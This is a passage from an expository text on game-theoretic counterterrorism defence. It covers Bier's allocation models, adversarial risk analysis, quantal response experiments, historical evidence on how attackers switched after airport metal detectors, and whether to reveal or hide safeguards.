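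chance of an attack on target 1 = P(a₁/a₂ > p₂/p₁)

The defender's expected loss is the chance of an attack on target 1 times p₁ × d₁, plus the chance of an attack on target 2 times p₂ × d₂. The defender has to estimate the distribution of a₁/a₂, and experts may find it easier to rank targets than to put numbers on them. *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences* (Wang and Bier, 2012) uses partial rankings from experts to estimate how much weight terrorists give to different features of a target.

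Suppose a successful attack would cause the defender a loss of 100 at target 1 and 20 at target 2. Attacks on target 1 succeed half the time. The defender thinks the attacker values target 1 between half and twice as much as target 2, with every ratio in that range equally likely. The table shows the effect of changing only the protection at target 2.

| Chance of success at target 2 | Chance that the attacker picks target 1 | Expected loss |
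|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 50 |
| 50% | 67% | 36.7 |
| 75% | 33% | 26.7 |
| 100% | 0% | 20 |

The defender should refuse even a free safeguard that cuts the chance of success at target 2 from 50% to 25%, because it would push every attacker to target 1 and raise the expected loss from 36.7 to 50. The defender would do best to leave target 2 unprotected, so that even an attacker who values target 1 twice as much has no reason to attack target 1.

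A minimax defender would not notice any of this. The worst attack is always the one on target 1, which causes an average loss of 50, so the minimax figure is 50 in every row and the free safeguard looks harmless.

Bier and colleagues proved that the effect is general: for any target, some level of protection is too high relative to the protection elsewhere. Spending heavily on targets of little value can therefore be harmful as well as wasteful. But the result probably doesn't justify removing existing protection. In the example, leaving target 2 open works perfectly only because the defender is sure that the ratio never exceeds 2, and a government could have good reasons not to expose people deliberately in order to draw an attack away from others. Bier also notes that occasional small attacks could be a sign that a defence is working, as they would be if every attacker went to target 2.

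It can also be right to leave a target undefended even if an attack there is certain to succeed. This is most likely when the budget is tight and the targets differ widely in value. Politicians find this hard to accept. The US government set up the Urban Area Security Initiative to direct money to the largest and highest-risk cities, but within about a year the list grew from seven cities to 80. Officials from small states argued that their citizens had a right to the same protection as anyone else, a claim about fairness, which the model doesn't include.

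The attacker's values can matter more than the defender's own. Mathews and Lowenberg (2012), in *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State and a Terrorist's Choice of Attack*, showed that a state that knows which of two sites a terrorist values more should put more security there, even if the state cares more about the other site. If the state knows the terrorist's values exactly, and the terrorist chooses only where to attack, the state should steer any attack towards the site whose value relative to the other is higher for the terrorist than for the state. For example, if the state would lose 100 from an attack on target 1 and 20 from an attack on target 2, it should steer the terrorist to target 2 unless the terrorist values target 1 more than five times as much as target 2.

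### Separate defenders and many targets

A defender who pays for both targets will take into account that protecting one endangers the other, but two defenders who each pay for their own have no reason to. Suppose two towns would each lose 100 in a successful attack, the attacker is equally likely to choose either, and attacks succeed half the time, so each town's expected loss is 25. A fence costs 10 and reduces an attack's chance of success to 40%. Suppose also that if only one town builds a fence, its chance of being the target falls from a half to a third.

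| | Cost to town 1 | Cost to town 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Only town 1 builds | 23.3 | 33.3 | 56.7 |
| Both build | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Each town is better off building whether or not the other does, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had. Bier calls this a "security race". It can happen without either town wishing the other harm, because each only needs to care less about the other's losses than its own. A single government can behave the same way if each of its agencies looks after one sector. The aviation agency might count every attack that moves from aircraft to trains as a success.

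Insurance could reduce the problem, although people usually worry that insured owners will neglect security. Uninsured owners may spend too much on security that only moves the attack to another building. An insurer that covers many buildings bears the loss wherever it falls, so it has a reason to reward only measures that reduce the total. In contrast, separate owners tend to spend too little on safeguards that also protect others. For example, protecting one computer from a virus also protects the computers it would have infected.

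With many similar targets, a single defender may be right to protect none of them. Fencing 50 such towns would cost 500 and reduce the expected loss from 50 to 40. Towns deciding separately might still build the fences, and Bier and colleagues found that the total waste can grow without limit as the number of targets rises.

If the attacker is more likely to choose one target than any of the others, the defender should act almost as if that target were the only one. Bier gives the example of a country with one large water system in its capital and many small ones elsewhere. Even if the attacker is indifferent between attacking the large system and some small one, the chance of an attack on any particular small system is tiny. Intelligence about the attacker's aims can therefore be worth more than additional fences, because it may show which few targets are worth protecting.

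### The attacker's outside option

So far the attacker has had to attack something. An outside option is what the attacker gains by not attacking, or by doing something outside the model, such as attacking another country. Bier and colleagues represent its value by a number K. The attacker strikes only if the highest a × p exceeds K. K is high if the attacker expects severe retaliation or would lose valuable foreign aid by attacking.

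A higher K can make protection either more or less valuable. In the example with losses of 100 and 20, suppose success at target 2 is worth 20 to the attacker and success at target 1 is worth between 10 and 40. An attack on either target succeeds half the time, and a safeguard would cut the chance of success at target 1 to 37.5%.

| Outside option K | Expected loss without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Benefit |
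|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.7 | 22.2 | 14.4 |
| 15 | 16.7 | 0 | 16.7 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At K = 15 the safeguard deters the attackers who would otherwise have struck target 1, but at K = 20 nobody would have attacked anyway. In Bier's interpretation of the US response to September 2001, more protection made sense because Americans had learned that al-Qaeda's outside option was worth less than they had thought. At the other extreme, close allies spend little on defences against each other.

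When there are too many targets to protect, the defender may do better to raise K than to harden any of them. Retaliation, sanctions and aid to those who stay peaceful can all raise K, but estimating how a terrorist group values these measures is much harder than estimating how a fence affects a bomb.

### Adversarial risk analysis

In the model of Bier and colleagues, the defender is unsure only about the attacker's values. The attacker may also misjudge the chance of success, or the defender may not know which of several groups is planning an attack. Adversarial risk analysis covers these cases. The defender puts probabilities on the attacker's aims and beliefs and derives from them a forecast of the attacker's choice. David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks introduced the method in 2009, mainly for auctions, and Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism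 Modeling*, applied it to terrorism. It works as follows:

1. The defender sets out their own decision, including the value of each outcome and the chance that each attack would succeed against each defence. The only thing missing is the chance of each attack.
2. The defender sets out the attacker's decision in the same way, but with a range of possible values for each number the defender doesn't know.
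3. A computer draws one value from each range and finds the best choice for an attacker with those values.
4. The computer repeats this many times. If an attack is the best choice in 30% of the draws, the defender gives it a 30% chance. If the attacker can see the defence, the computer makes a separate forecast for each one.
5. The defender chooses the defence with the best average result under these forecasts.

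The experts still supply probabilities, but about what the attacker wants and believes instead of what the attacker will do.

Rios and Rios Insua give an example with invented figures in which the US government decides whether to put undercover marshals on all flights. The government's best outcome, no marshals and no successful hijacking, scores 100. Marshals are costly, so the score with them is 80 if no hijacking succeeds. A successful hijacking scores 0 with marshals and 10 without. An attempt would succeed 10% of the time against marshals and 80% otherwise. On these figures, if the terrorists can't see whether there are marshals, the government should use them when the chance of an attempt is above about 31%.

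The government thinks there is an 80% chance that the terrorists belong to a more determined class. For this class, success is worth between 50 and 100, most likely near 100, and staying at home is worth between 0 and 50, most likely near 0. Terrorists in this class put their chance of success below 50% if there are marshals and above 50% if there are not. The other class has wider ranges.

If the terrorists in the example knew whether there were marshals, these ranges imply that they would attempt an attack in about 52% of draws with marshals and 95% without. The government's average score would be about 76 with marshals and 32 without, so it would use them. Marshals deter some attempts because in those draws the terrorists value staying at home, their outside option, more than attacking a defended target.

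Even this small problem, with two defences and two choices for the terrorists, uses 14 ranges. A larger problem is also hard to compute, because the computer has to solve the attacker's problem many times before it can solve the defender's. Camacho, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2025), in *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games*, reduce the work by sampling defences, attacks and outcomes together, so that each defence turns up in proportion to its average value to the defender. The defence that turns up most often is then the best. They applied the method to a disinformation campaign. The method makes the computation faster, but somebody still has to justify the ranges.

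### Reasoning about the other side's reasoning

The marshals in the original example are undercover, so the terrorists have to guess whether the government is using them. To predict that guess, the government has to consider how the terrorists think the government decides. That depends on what the terrorists think the government expects them to do, and so on without end.

Game theorists usually end this regress by assuming common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, or at least that both know the same probability distribution for them. Rios and Rios Insua consider this unrealistic for terrorism, where both sides hide what they know. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender instead follows the chain only as far as the available information allows. The defender then estimates the next probability directly, or treats all the options as equally likely if there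 is no information, and checks whether changing that estimate would change the decision. In the example, the government models how the more determined terrorists analyse its choice. It knows too little to do this for the other class, so it assumes they think that marshals are likely.

A player's level is the number of steps of reasoning it does about its opponent. A level-0 player doesn't reason about the opponent, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 opponent, and a level-2 player responds to a level-1 opponent. Camacho and colleagues stop at a level-2 defender. The attacker this defender faces tries to do as well as possible but doesn't expect the defender to act strategically. In the related cognitive hierarchy model, players respond to a mixture of all the lower levels.

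A visible defence removes most of the problem, because an attacker who can see the safeguard doesn't need to know why the defender bought it. The common-knowledge objection is therefore weaker against the model of Bier and colleagues, in which only the attacker's own values and the visible defences affect the attack. In a three-stage model, the regress can return at the last move, because an attacker who sees a vaccine stockpile may still have to guess where the government will send it.

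It is unclear how much a forecast of the attacker helps decision-makers. In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) asked 80 people to defend a simulated computer network with six vulnerable points against an AI attacker that learned as it played. The half who also saw probabilities derived from a model of the attacker did not protect reliably more data overall than the rest. But the study could detect only a fairly large effect, and the attacker moved mostly at random in the early rounds, when there was little to forecast.

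### Attackers who don't always pick the best option

Adversarial risk analysis, as described here, assumes that the attacker always picks the option that seems best to them. The forecast is uncertain because the defender doesn't know the attacker's aims and beliefs. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Seth Guikema had earlier proposed making the probability of each attack proportional to its value to the attacker. Rios and Rios Insua objected that an attacker who maximises value would choose the best option with certainty. Their logic is right, but real people make mistakes, and they make more of them when the options are close in value.

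Quantal response, the model behind the Coast Guard's port patrols, describes this kind of error. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, write the chance that the attacker picks target i as:

qᵢ = exp(λUᵢ) / Σ exp(λUₖ)

Here Uᵢ is the attacker's expected gain from target i, and the sum runs over the targets. The number λ measures how reliably the attacker picks the better option. At λ = 0 every target is equally likely, and as λ grows the choice approaches the best response. With λ = 0.55 and two targets worth 3 and 1, the attacker picks the better one 75% of the time. Because λ depends on the units of Uᵢ, an analyst can't take a value from a game scored in points and apply it to gains measured in deaths or dollars.

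Unlike minimax, the formula also gives a different result if the analyst lists the same attack twice. If the list includes the target worth 1 twice under different names, the calculated chance that the attacker picks the better target falls from 75% to 60%, even though the actual targets are the same.

### Tests with human players

Yang and colleagues tested the formula in an online game modelled on the eight terminals at Los Angeles airport. Three of the game's eight gates had guards, and players chose one gate to attack. They could see the probability of a guard at each gate and what they would win or lose there. At least 80 people played each version, and they earned 50 cents plus a bonus that averaged $1.45 over 40 rounds.

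The researchers estimated λ at 0.55 from one group of players, then tested several guard schedules against a new group. Schedules based on quantal response did better on average than the minimax schedule in all seven sets of payoffs. They also beat a schedule designed for a perfectly rational attacker in six of the seven, and the difference in the remaining set was too small to be reliable. As expected, the minimax schedule usually had the best worst-case result.

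Some players made plainly bad choices. Two other schedules left one gate almost unguarded because it offered attackers a reward of only 1 and a penalty of 10. About 10% of players attacked it anyway, causing the defender considerable losses. Quantal response assigns every gate some probability of attack, so a schedule based on it is less exposed to such attacks.

Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, later used a method that does not forecast what the attacker will do. It limits the defender's loss from an attacker's mistake in proportion to the attacker's own loss from that mistake. In tests on 100 sets of payoffs, the method did better than the quantal response formula, even after the researchers had re-estimated λ from plenty of data.

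Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, thought the trouble was in the expected gain U, which few people calculate in their heads. They replaced it with a simple weighted sum:

−9.85 × (chance of a guard) + 0.37 × (reward) + 0.15 × (penalty, a negative number)

With these weights, a 10-percentage-point rise in the chance of a guard deters players about as much as losing 2.7 points of reward. The new formula fitted the players' choices in 51% of the test games, compared with 8% for the original. Schedules based on it did reliably better than those from the method of Pita and colleagues in 13 of 22 sets of payoffs, and reliably worse in one. When that method used the same weighted sum and a better-chosen limit on losses, the new schedules did reliably better in five sets and reliably worse in three.

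Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test with 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The experts played somewhat better than the online workers, with a λ of 0.91 against 0.77, but were far from perfect. The new schedules beat those designed for a perfectly rational attacker in all 22 sets of payoffs, and did so reliably in 19. Compared with the method of Pita and colleagues, they were reliably better in six sets and reliably worse in three.

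These are good reasons not to plan for an attacker who never errs. But the researchers set the players' rewards and displayed them on the screen, so the defender knew what the players wanted. The experiments therefore give little guidance on what to assume about an attacker whose aims are uncertain. The best weights also changed with the players and the number of gates, so an analyst would have to estimate them again for real attackers.

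### What minimax gives up

The patrol described earlier shows how a defender can lose by ignoring what the attacker wants. One guard covers two targets worth 100 and 60 to the defender, and minimax puts the guard at the first on 62.5% of nights. Suppose the defender has reason to believe that the attacker values the targets at 40 and 120, perhaps because the second has symbolic value.

| Share of nights at the first target | Expected loss if the attacker wants the symbol | Expected loss if the attacker wants the most damage |
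|---|---|---|
| 62.5% (minimax) | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 30 | 50 |
| 26% | 15.6 | 74 |

A defender who correctly believes that the attacker wants the symbol can cut the loss from the minimax value of 37.5 to 15.6. The guard spends most nights at the second target but leaves it open on 26% of them, just often enough that the attacker still prefers it. If the defender is wrong, the loss rises to 74. This patrol therefore has a lower expected loss than minimax only if the defender is more than 62.5% sure that the attacker wants the symbol.

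This kind of calculation takes a few minutes and is worth doing before a more elaborate analysis, because the best purchase may be the same whatever the attacker wants. If the best purchase depends on how the attacker compares a few targets, an analyst can use the model of Bier and colleagues with little more than a range for that comparison. The model can also reveal a safeguard that would push attacks towards a more valuable target.

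Adversarial risk analysis costs much more and makes sense for a large purchase when intelligence agencies know something about particular groups. Without such knowledge, the ranges are guesses, and a forecast built from 14 guesses may look more reliable than it is. Quantal response needs a record of many choices by similar attackers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the authorities could collect enough data on fare dodging or illegal logging, but a terrorist group that has attacked twice provides almost no data for estimating λ.

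## Checking the assumptions against what past attackers did

A minimax defender in a three-stage model makes five assumptions about the attacker:

1. The attacker notices the safeguards before choosing.
2. The attacker can switch to another target, weapon or route.
3. The attacker picks the option that best serves their own aims.
4. The attacker wants to do as much damage as possible.
5. The attacker's aims stay the same for as long as the safeguard is in use.

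Any of these assumptions can be true while another is false. For example, a hijacker who only wants a flight to Cuba and has no wish to hurt anyone may still notice a metal detector and give up. The evidence comes mostly from aircraft hijackings, which were common enough around 1970 for statistical work, and from the few groups that sought weapons of mass killing. Nearly all of it predates attackers' use of AI.

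### Metal detectors and embassy walls

US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. Before then, there were more than 16 hijackings a quarter worldwide. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) studied how metal detector screening and five other policies affected transnational terrorism (attacks that involve more than one country). It used quarterly counts of each type of attack from 1968 to 1988.

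They combined two techniques. A vector autoregression predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of every type, which allows for attacks that tend to rise together or replace one another. An intervention analysis adds a term for the policy, equal to 0 before the policy starts and 1 afterwards. In simplified form:

attacks of type i = constant + effects of recent attacks of all types + bᵢ × policy + chance variation

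The number bᵢ is the immediate change in attacks of type i when the policy starts. If it is negative for hijackings and positive for kidnappings, attackers may have switched from hijacking to kidnapping.

*Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) estimates that the detectors were associated with 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, almost 12 more hostage incidents that didn't involve aircraft, and 7 more assassinations. The results for embassies were similar. The United States fortified its embassies and missions in October 1976, and attacks on its diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three. Enders and Sandler found that, in the long run, fortification reduced the number of times attackers seized a building and held people inside, but increased assassinations of diplomats and soldiers who had left the protected compounds.

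The figures for metal detectors add up to five extra attacks a quarter, but that total counts a hijacking that can endanger 150 people the same as an assassination that may kill one. Sandler thought that the attackers had moved to attacks that harmed society more. That may be right, but an analyst would need the damage from each type of attack to check it.

Later work supports the general pattern. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention measures, summarises a 2006 review of five studies by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley. On average, airport security was followed by about six fewer hijackings per period and about seven more attacks of other kinds. Both changes were statistically significant, but the change in total attacks was not. We would expect this if attackers had simply switched to other kinds of attack, although a moderate rise or fall in the total could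 also have gone undetected. The five studies also aren't fully independent, because four used data from the same two decades.

### Who stopped hijacking

The case for substitution holds only if the people who gave up hijacking also took up kidnapping and assassination. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, give some reason to doubt this. They analysed more than 800 hijacking attempts before 1986 and estimated how each policy changed the rate of new attempts. They had to treat the detectors and other measures of early 1973, including police at checkpoints, as one policy. The table converts their estimates into percentages.

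| Type of hijacking | Attempts analysed | Change in rate after the 1973 measures |
|---|---|---|
| From US airports | 265 | 80% lower |
| From other airports | 556 | 48% lower |
| Not terrorist | 700 | 63% lower |
| Terrorist | 123 | 47% lower, not statistically significant |

The 123 cases are too few to establish Dugan and colleagues' conclusion that the measures had deterred ordinary hijackers but not terrorists. Their estimate for terrorists is consistent with anything from a 77% fall to a 17% rise, and they acknowledged that the difference between the two groups was only weak evidence for this conclusion.

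The number 123 matters more. It equals less than two years of hijackings at the rate before the detectors, about 64 a year. If Dugan and colleagues classified the cases correctly, most of the hijackers who gave up hijacking in 1973 wanted a ransom or a free flight, and they are unlikely to have become assassins instead. Some terrorists probably did switch, but part of the rise in other attacks may have been unrelated to the detectors. Yearly totals don't help much, since they were erratic even before the detectors. Sandler's table shows 264 transnational attacks in 1971, 558 in 1972 and 345 in 1973.

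### How easily attackers switch

Criminologists have long found that preventing one crime doesn't always cause another. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, note that prevention can also reduce crimes it wasn't meant to affect, which they call a diffusion of benefits. To avoid mixing terrorists with ordinary hijackers, they studied terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before airport metal detectors were introduced. They found some displacement to other attacks and some diffusion.

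The evidence from after September 2001 is also mixed. *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) tested whether better security inside the United States had pushed attacks onto American targets abroad, and found that it had not. However, the United States was also attacking al-Qaeda at the time, which could have hidden such a shift. Enders, in work listed on the University of Alabama's *Working Papers > Terrorism* page, found that attacks had moved towards the Middle East and Asia, but mostly not towards the poorer countries where he had expected them to go. Hostage-taking, which is logistically complex, also became a smaller share of all attacks, and simple bombings became a larger share of the deadly ones.

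Attackers can also change who they attack. Mathews and Lowenberg cite a 2010 study by Brandt and Sandler, which found that terrorists turned to businesses and private individuals as governments protected their officials and soldiers better. Attackers can change when they attack, too. After the US air raid on Libya in 1986, attacks on American and British targets rose and then returned to their old level within months. Sandler attributes this to terrorists bringing forward attacks they had planned for later. A model with a single attack leaves out such changes in timing, and a defender who counts attacks for only a few months after buying a safeguard may conclude that it prevented attacks that were only postponed.

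In the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, Enders concluded from his work with Sandler that defensive policies do little to thwart terrorism because terrorists look for the weakest link. This probably overstates the evidence, since switching to another kind of attack takes resources and the new attack may do less damage. Sandler's recommendation is more useful for someone choosing safeguards. He favoured policies that reduce terrorists' resources, because these should reduce attacks of every kind.

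### What attackers notice

The detectors were public and easy to see. US airports had tightened their screening of passengers and baggage less visibly in January 1972, and hijackings from those airports didn't fall. Dugan and colleagues suggest that would-be hijackers may not have known about the earlier measure.

But the difference could also reflect how well the measures worked. For flights from US airports, the estimated chance that a hijacking would succeed fell from 30% to 5% after the 1973 measures, while the 1972 screening had no detectable effect on success. The detectors may have deterred people because they worked better, or because the measures together had become hard to defeat.

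Potential hijackers also seem to have watched how other hijackings turned out. Dugan and colleagues found that attempts became more frequent after several successes close together. They also describe an earlier study by Holden of hijackings in the United States between 1968 and 1972, which found that each successful hijacking for ransom led to about two more attempts, typically within a month and a half, and that failed hijackings led to none. A safeguard that causes one public failure might therefore also deter attackers other than the one it stops.

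Punishments had less effect when attackers didn't expect to face them. In 1984 the United States introduced sentences of up to life imprisonment for taking Americans hostage anywhere in the world. Enders and Sandler found that this tougher policy had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks. Most such attacks happened abroad, and foreign governments often wouldn't hand over the suspects. In contrast, hijackings to Cuba fell after Cuba made hijacking a crime, because hijackers could now expect prison on arrival.

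Some attackers learn about a defence only when they reach it. *Does More Security at Airports Make Us Safer* (Buchanan, Daniel and Pearce, 2016) reports that, according to Turkish officials, the men who attacked Istanbul's main airport in 2016 first tried to enter the terminal and were turned away at the security screening. They then came back with other weapons and attacked. They had apparently not planned around the screening, even though every passenger passed through it, but they adapted quickly. A defender who assumed that the attackers saw everything in advance would have been wrong, but would still have been right to worry that they would find a way around the screening.

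### Whether attackers choose well

Most of this evidence also supports the assumption that attackers pick, at least roughly, the option that best serves their aims. They avoided hijackings when hijackings became harder, and they ignored penalties they were unlikely to suffer. Laboratory players behaved similarly but also made many mistakes, as real attackers do. Sandler thought that the 1993 World Trade Center bombers could have killed more people than died there in 2001 if they had carried out their plan slightly differently.

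Sandler argues that suicide attacks need not contradict the assumption, because a person may value the approval of a group, a reward in heaven or money for their family more than staying alive. This is plausible, but it also makes the assumption almost impossible to disprove, since an analyst can explain any choice afterwards by adding a suitable aim. To really test the assumption, the analyst would have to write down the attacker's aims before seeing what the attacker chose.

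A safeguard could even make a target more attractive to some attackers. Mathews and Lowenberg mention terrorists who might want the prestige of hitting a heavily guarded site, and Bier mentions computer hackers who enjoy breaking into the most secure systems. Neither source gives data on how common such attackers are, but any calculation that assumes protection lowers a target's appeal would be wrong for them.

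### Whether attackers want the most damage

Most terrorists have not killed many people. Sandler's table records 3,827 transnational attacks and 2,490 deaths from 1990 to 1999, or about two deaths for every three attacks. The fourth assumption is false for the many attackers who wanted prisoners released, publicity or a ransom, because a hostage is useful for these purposes only while alive.

The assumption is less clearly false for the groups that interest biodefence planners. Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese cult, recruited scientists and raised hundreds of millions of dollars from its followers. In March 1995 it released a nerve agent in the crowded Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. Al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, met a Pakistani nuclear scientist before September 2001 and claimed to have material for a nuclear weapon, which was almost certainly untrue. Al-Qaeda's branch in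 Iraq put chlorine in bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the victims died from the explosions rather than the gas. That branch later became the Islamic State, which at its height ruled more people than live in New York City. It used chlorine dozens of times and made weak mustard gas, but never built an effective programme.

Simpler methods have often killed more people than complex ones. In 2016 a gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five, and the FBI concluded that the sender was one of the US government's biological weapons researchers. The 1993 World Trade Center bomb cost about $400 and did $550 million of damage.

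A group that wants to kill as many people as possible may still sensibly choose guns and bombs. Suppose a bombing has an 80% chance of killing 40 people and an attempt with a pathogen has a 1% chance of killing 2,000. The expected damage is 32 deaths for the bomb and 20 for the pathogen, so the group picks the bomb. If the pathogen's chance of success rose above 1.6%, the group would switch.

Other reasons for keeping to guns and bombs would be harder to remove. A group may prefer the methods its members know, or fear losing its supporters or starting an epidemic that reaches its own people. The reason matters because a weapon that becomes easier to make will attract a group that lacked the skill but not one that objected to using it. Aum, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State all pursued these weapons, and their poor results probably had more to do with problems of skill and reliability than with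 reluctance. We know much less about the groups that never tried. They may have had moral or political objections, or concluded that they would fail.

### Was the threat exaggerated?

After September 2001, senior US officials became preoccupied with terrorists who might obtain weapons of mass destruction. This fear contributed to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which rested partly on the false belief that Iraq had such weapons and might give them to al-Qaeda. Officials seem to have exaggerated what terrorists could do. If a group with Aum's money and scientists could kill only 13 people in a packed subway, al-Qaeda was unlikely to do far better from caves and safe houses. Sandler reported in 2003 that many terrorism experts already wanted governments to concentrate on conventional attacks.

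The best argument against relying on past attacks is September 11, 2001. Before that day, only 14 transnational terrorist incidents had killed more than 100 people, and none had killed more than 500. An analyst could have used those figures in August 2001 to dismiss a warning about an attack that would kill thousands. Yet hijackers in Karachi had already planned to crash an airliner into an Israeli city in 1986, and hijackers in Algiers had planned to crash one into Paris in 1994. Commandos stopped both attacks on the ground. The economist Thomas Schelling had warned in 1962, in his preface to a book about Pearl Harbor, that planners tend to treat the unfamiliar as improbable.

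Both arguments can be right. The officials' critics have a good case about what groups could do with the skills they had. But several groups kept trying despite poor results, which suggests that they did not fail for lack of interest. The historical record is therefore reassuring only while the technical obstacles remain.

The small number of cases also limits how reassuring the record is. Aum, al-Qaeda, its Iraqi branch and the Islamic State make four programmes at most, and the last two were one organisation at different times. If each of four separate programmes had a 25% chance of killing thousands of people, the chance that all four failed would still be 32%. A planner can't tell from four failures whether the next attempt has a 1% or a 25% chance of success, and in the example above the group would choose differently in the two cases.

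### Taking attackers at their word

An analyst might learn more about a group's aims from what its leaders say and write. The National Research Council did this in a small way with al-Qaeda's captured training manual. A fuller list of aims would separate the group's ultimate goals, such as the withdrawal of foreign troops, from the means of achieving them, such as attracting recruits or frightening the public.

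But public statements can mislead. In November 2001 bin Laden told a journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Anyone who took this literally would have overestimated the group's capabilities and perhaps misread its intentions. Other aims stay hidden until it is too late for defenders to act on them. The Karachi hijackers' plan came out only at their trial, two years after the hijacking.

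Checking a list of a group's aims with other experts shows whether they agree, but they may all have read the same statements. A better test would be to derive the group's likely targets from the list and compare them with attacks that nobody used in drawing it up. For example, the September 2001 attackers struck the Pentagon and apparently meant to hit the Capitol, which fits a wish to strike at American power better than a wish only to kill as many people as possible. But this is an explanation after the fact, and few groups have carried out enough large attacks for a proper test.

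A list of aims can also go out of date. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, the main motive for transnational terrorism shifted from Marxism to religion. Sandler argues that religious groups often care less about winning over outsiders and regard a whole population as the enemy. By 2000 he and Enders had found that an attack was about 17 percentage points more likely to kill or injure someone than before the end of the Cold War. Palestinian groups seem to have changed their behaviour over much shorter periods, as public support and competition between them rose and fell. The fifth assumption is therefore reasonable for a patrol schedule that police can revise every few months, but doubtful for a building or a stockpile meant to last 30 years.

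### Using the assumptions

The strongest evidence is that many attackers notice obvious defences and respond sensibly to them. There is also fairly good evidence that some switch to a similar attack when one is available, as when assassins waited for diplomats to leave a fortified embassy. There is more reason to doubt that a group will switch from bombs to a pathogen, because the groups that tried mostly failed. The assumption that attackers want to do the most damage is wrong for most terrorists and uncertain even for the few who sought the worst weapons.

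*Modeling Risk of Future Terrorist Attacks*, from the terrorism research consortium START, found that metal detectors and laws against terrorism reduced hijackings but did not work against other kinds of attack, and that some measures in Northern Ireland were followed by more terrorism. These findings are a reason not to rely on any single estimate of switching. An analyst could instead solve the model once with free switching and once with none. If the best safeguard differs between the two, it is worth finding out which alternatives the group in question could use, since averages over hundreds of hijackers may be a poor guide to what one group will do.

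## Deciding what to reveal about the defences

The less visible screening that US airports introduced in 1972 may have had no effect on hijackings because would-be hijackers didn't know about it. The defender therefore has to decide both which safeguard to use and what to tell the attacker about it. The defender can announce the safeguard, hide it or misrepresent it, for example by claiming to have more guards than there are.

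An attacker who knows the true defences picks the best option against them. One who has been told nothing picks the best option against a guess, and one who believes a false claim responds to the claimed defences instead of the real ones. What the defender says affects which attack the attacker picks, or whether there is an attack at all, but not the damage that each attack would do.

### Announcing a safeguard

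Suppose attack A would cause the defender a loss of 100 and attack B a loss of 30, while the attacker values success at 60 for A and 50 for B. Both attacks would succeed without a safeguard. The defender has a safeguard that halves A's chance of success.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's expected gain, if unaware of the safeguard | 60 | 50 |
| Attacker's expected gain, if aware of it | 30 | 50 |
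| Defender's expected loss, with the safeguard in place | 50 | 30 |

An attacker who doesn't know about the safeguard picks A, and the defender loses 50 on average. If the defender announces the safeguard, the attacker picks B and the defender loses 30. Announcing it can also deter the attacker completely. If not attacking is worth 55 to the attacker, an attacker who knows about the safeguard doesn't attack, while one who doesn't know still attacks A.

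In Bier's model, the defender always does at least as well by publishing the allocation as by hiding it. The defender could publish the allocation that would have been best in secret, and an attacker who had guessed it correctly would respond in the same way. The defender can also publish a different allocation that steers the attacker towards a less harmful target. A defender who has spent the money badly, by guarding minor sites and leaving valuable ones open, might still prefer to hide the allocation.

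The result depends on several assumptions, including that the defender can divide spending as finely as necessary, with diminishing returns. Air marshals don't fit this assumption, because a flight either has a marshal or doesn't. If there are too few marshals for every flight, hijackers could use a published list of the guarded flights to choose an unguarded one. Bier suggests that if every flight had a marshal, it might be better for the marshals to carry their weapons openly.

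The attacker must also know what each target is worth. Hackers looking for secret files may not know which computer holds them, so a defender can set up decoys (honey pots) that seem to contain something valuable. Other attackers might judge a target's value by how well it is protected. The defender could then hide what it spends on protection, or mislead the attacker by guarding something worthless. An attacker who wants the prestige of beating a strong defence might be drawn to a target because its defences were announced. Bier had not analysed these exceptions rigorously, but warned against concluding from the model that secrecy has no role.

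### Hiding the response

Brown and colleagues considered a narrower kind of secrecy, in which the attacker sees what the defender has bought but knows nothing about how the defender could respond to an attack. This attacker wants to cause the most damage, so it compares attacks by the damage each would do before any response.

If the response reduces the damage from every attack by the same percentage, hiding it gains nothing. Here it saves 30%:

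| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Damage before the response | 100 | 80 |
| Damage after the response | 70 | 56 |

The attacker picks A either way, and the final damage is 70. The same is true of any response that leaves the attacks and packages ranked in the same order. Brown and colleagues thought the defender should broadcast such a capability to try to deter attacks. If the outside option were worth 75, an attacker who knew about the response would give up, because even the best attack would do only 70.

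It is different if the response is a medicine that works only against A:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Damage before the response | 100 | 80 |
| Damage after the response | 30 | 80 |

An attacker who doesn't know about the medicine picks A and does 30 units of damage, while one who knows picks B and does 80, so secrecy prevents 50 units of damage. Brown and colleagues conjectured that the defender should hide a response if it is much better or much worse against a few attacks than against the rest, and if knowing about it would change the attacker's choice. They did not prove this, and they warned that the effect of secrecy is extremely hard to predict, especially on real attackers.

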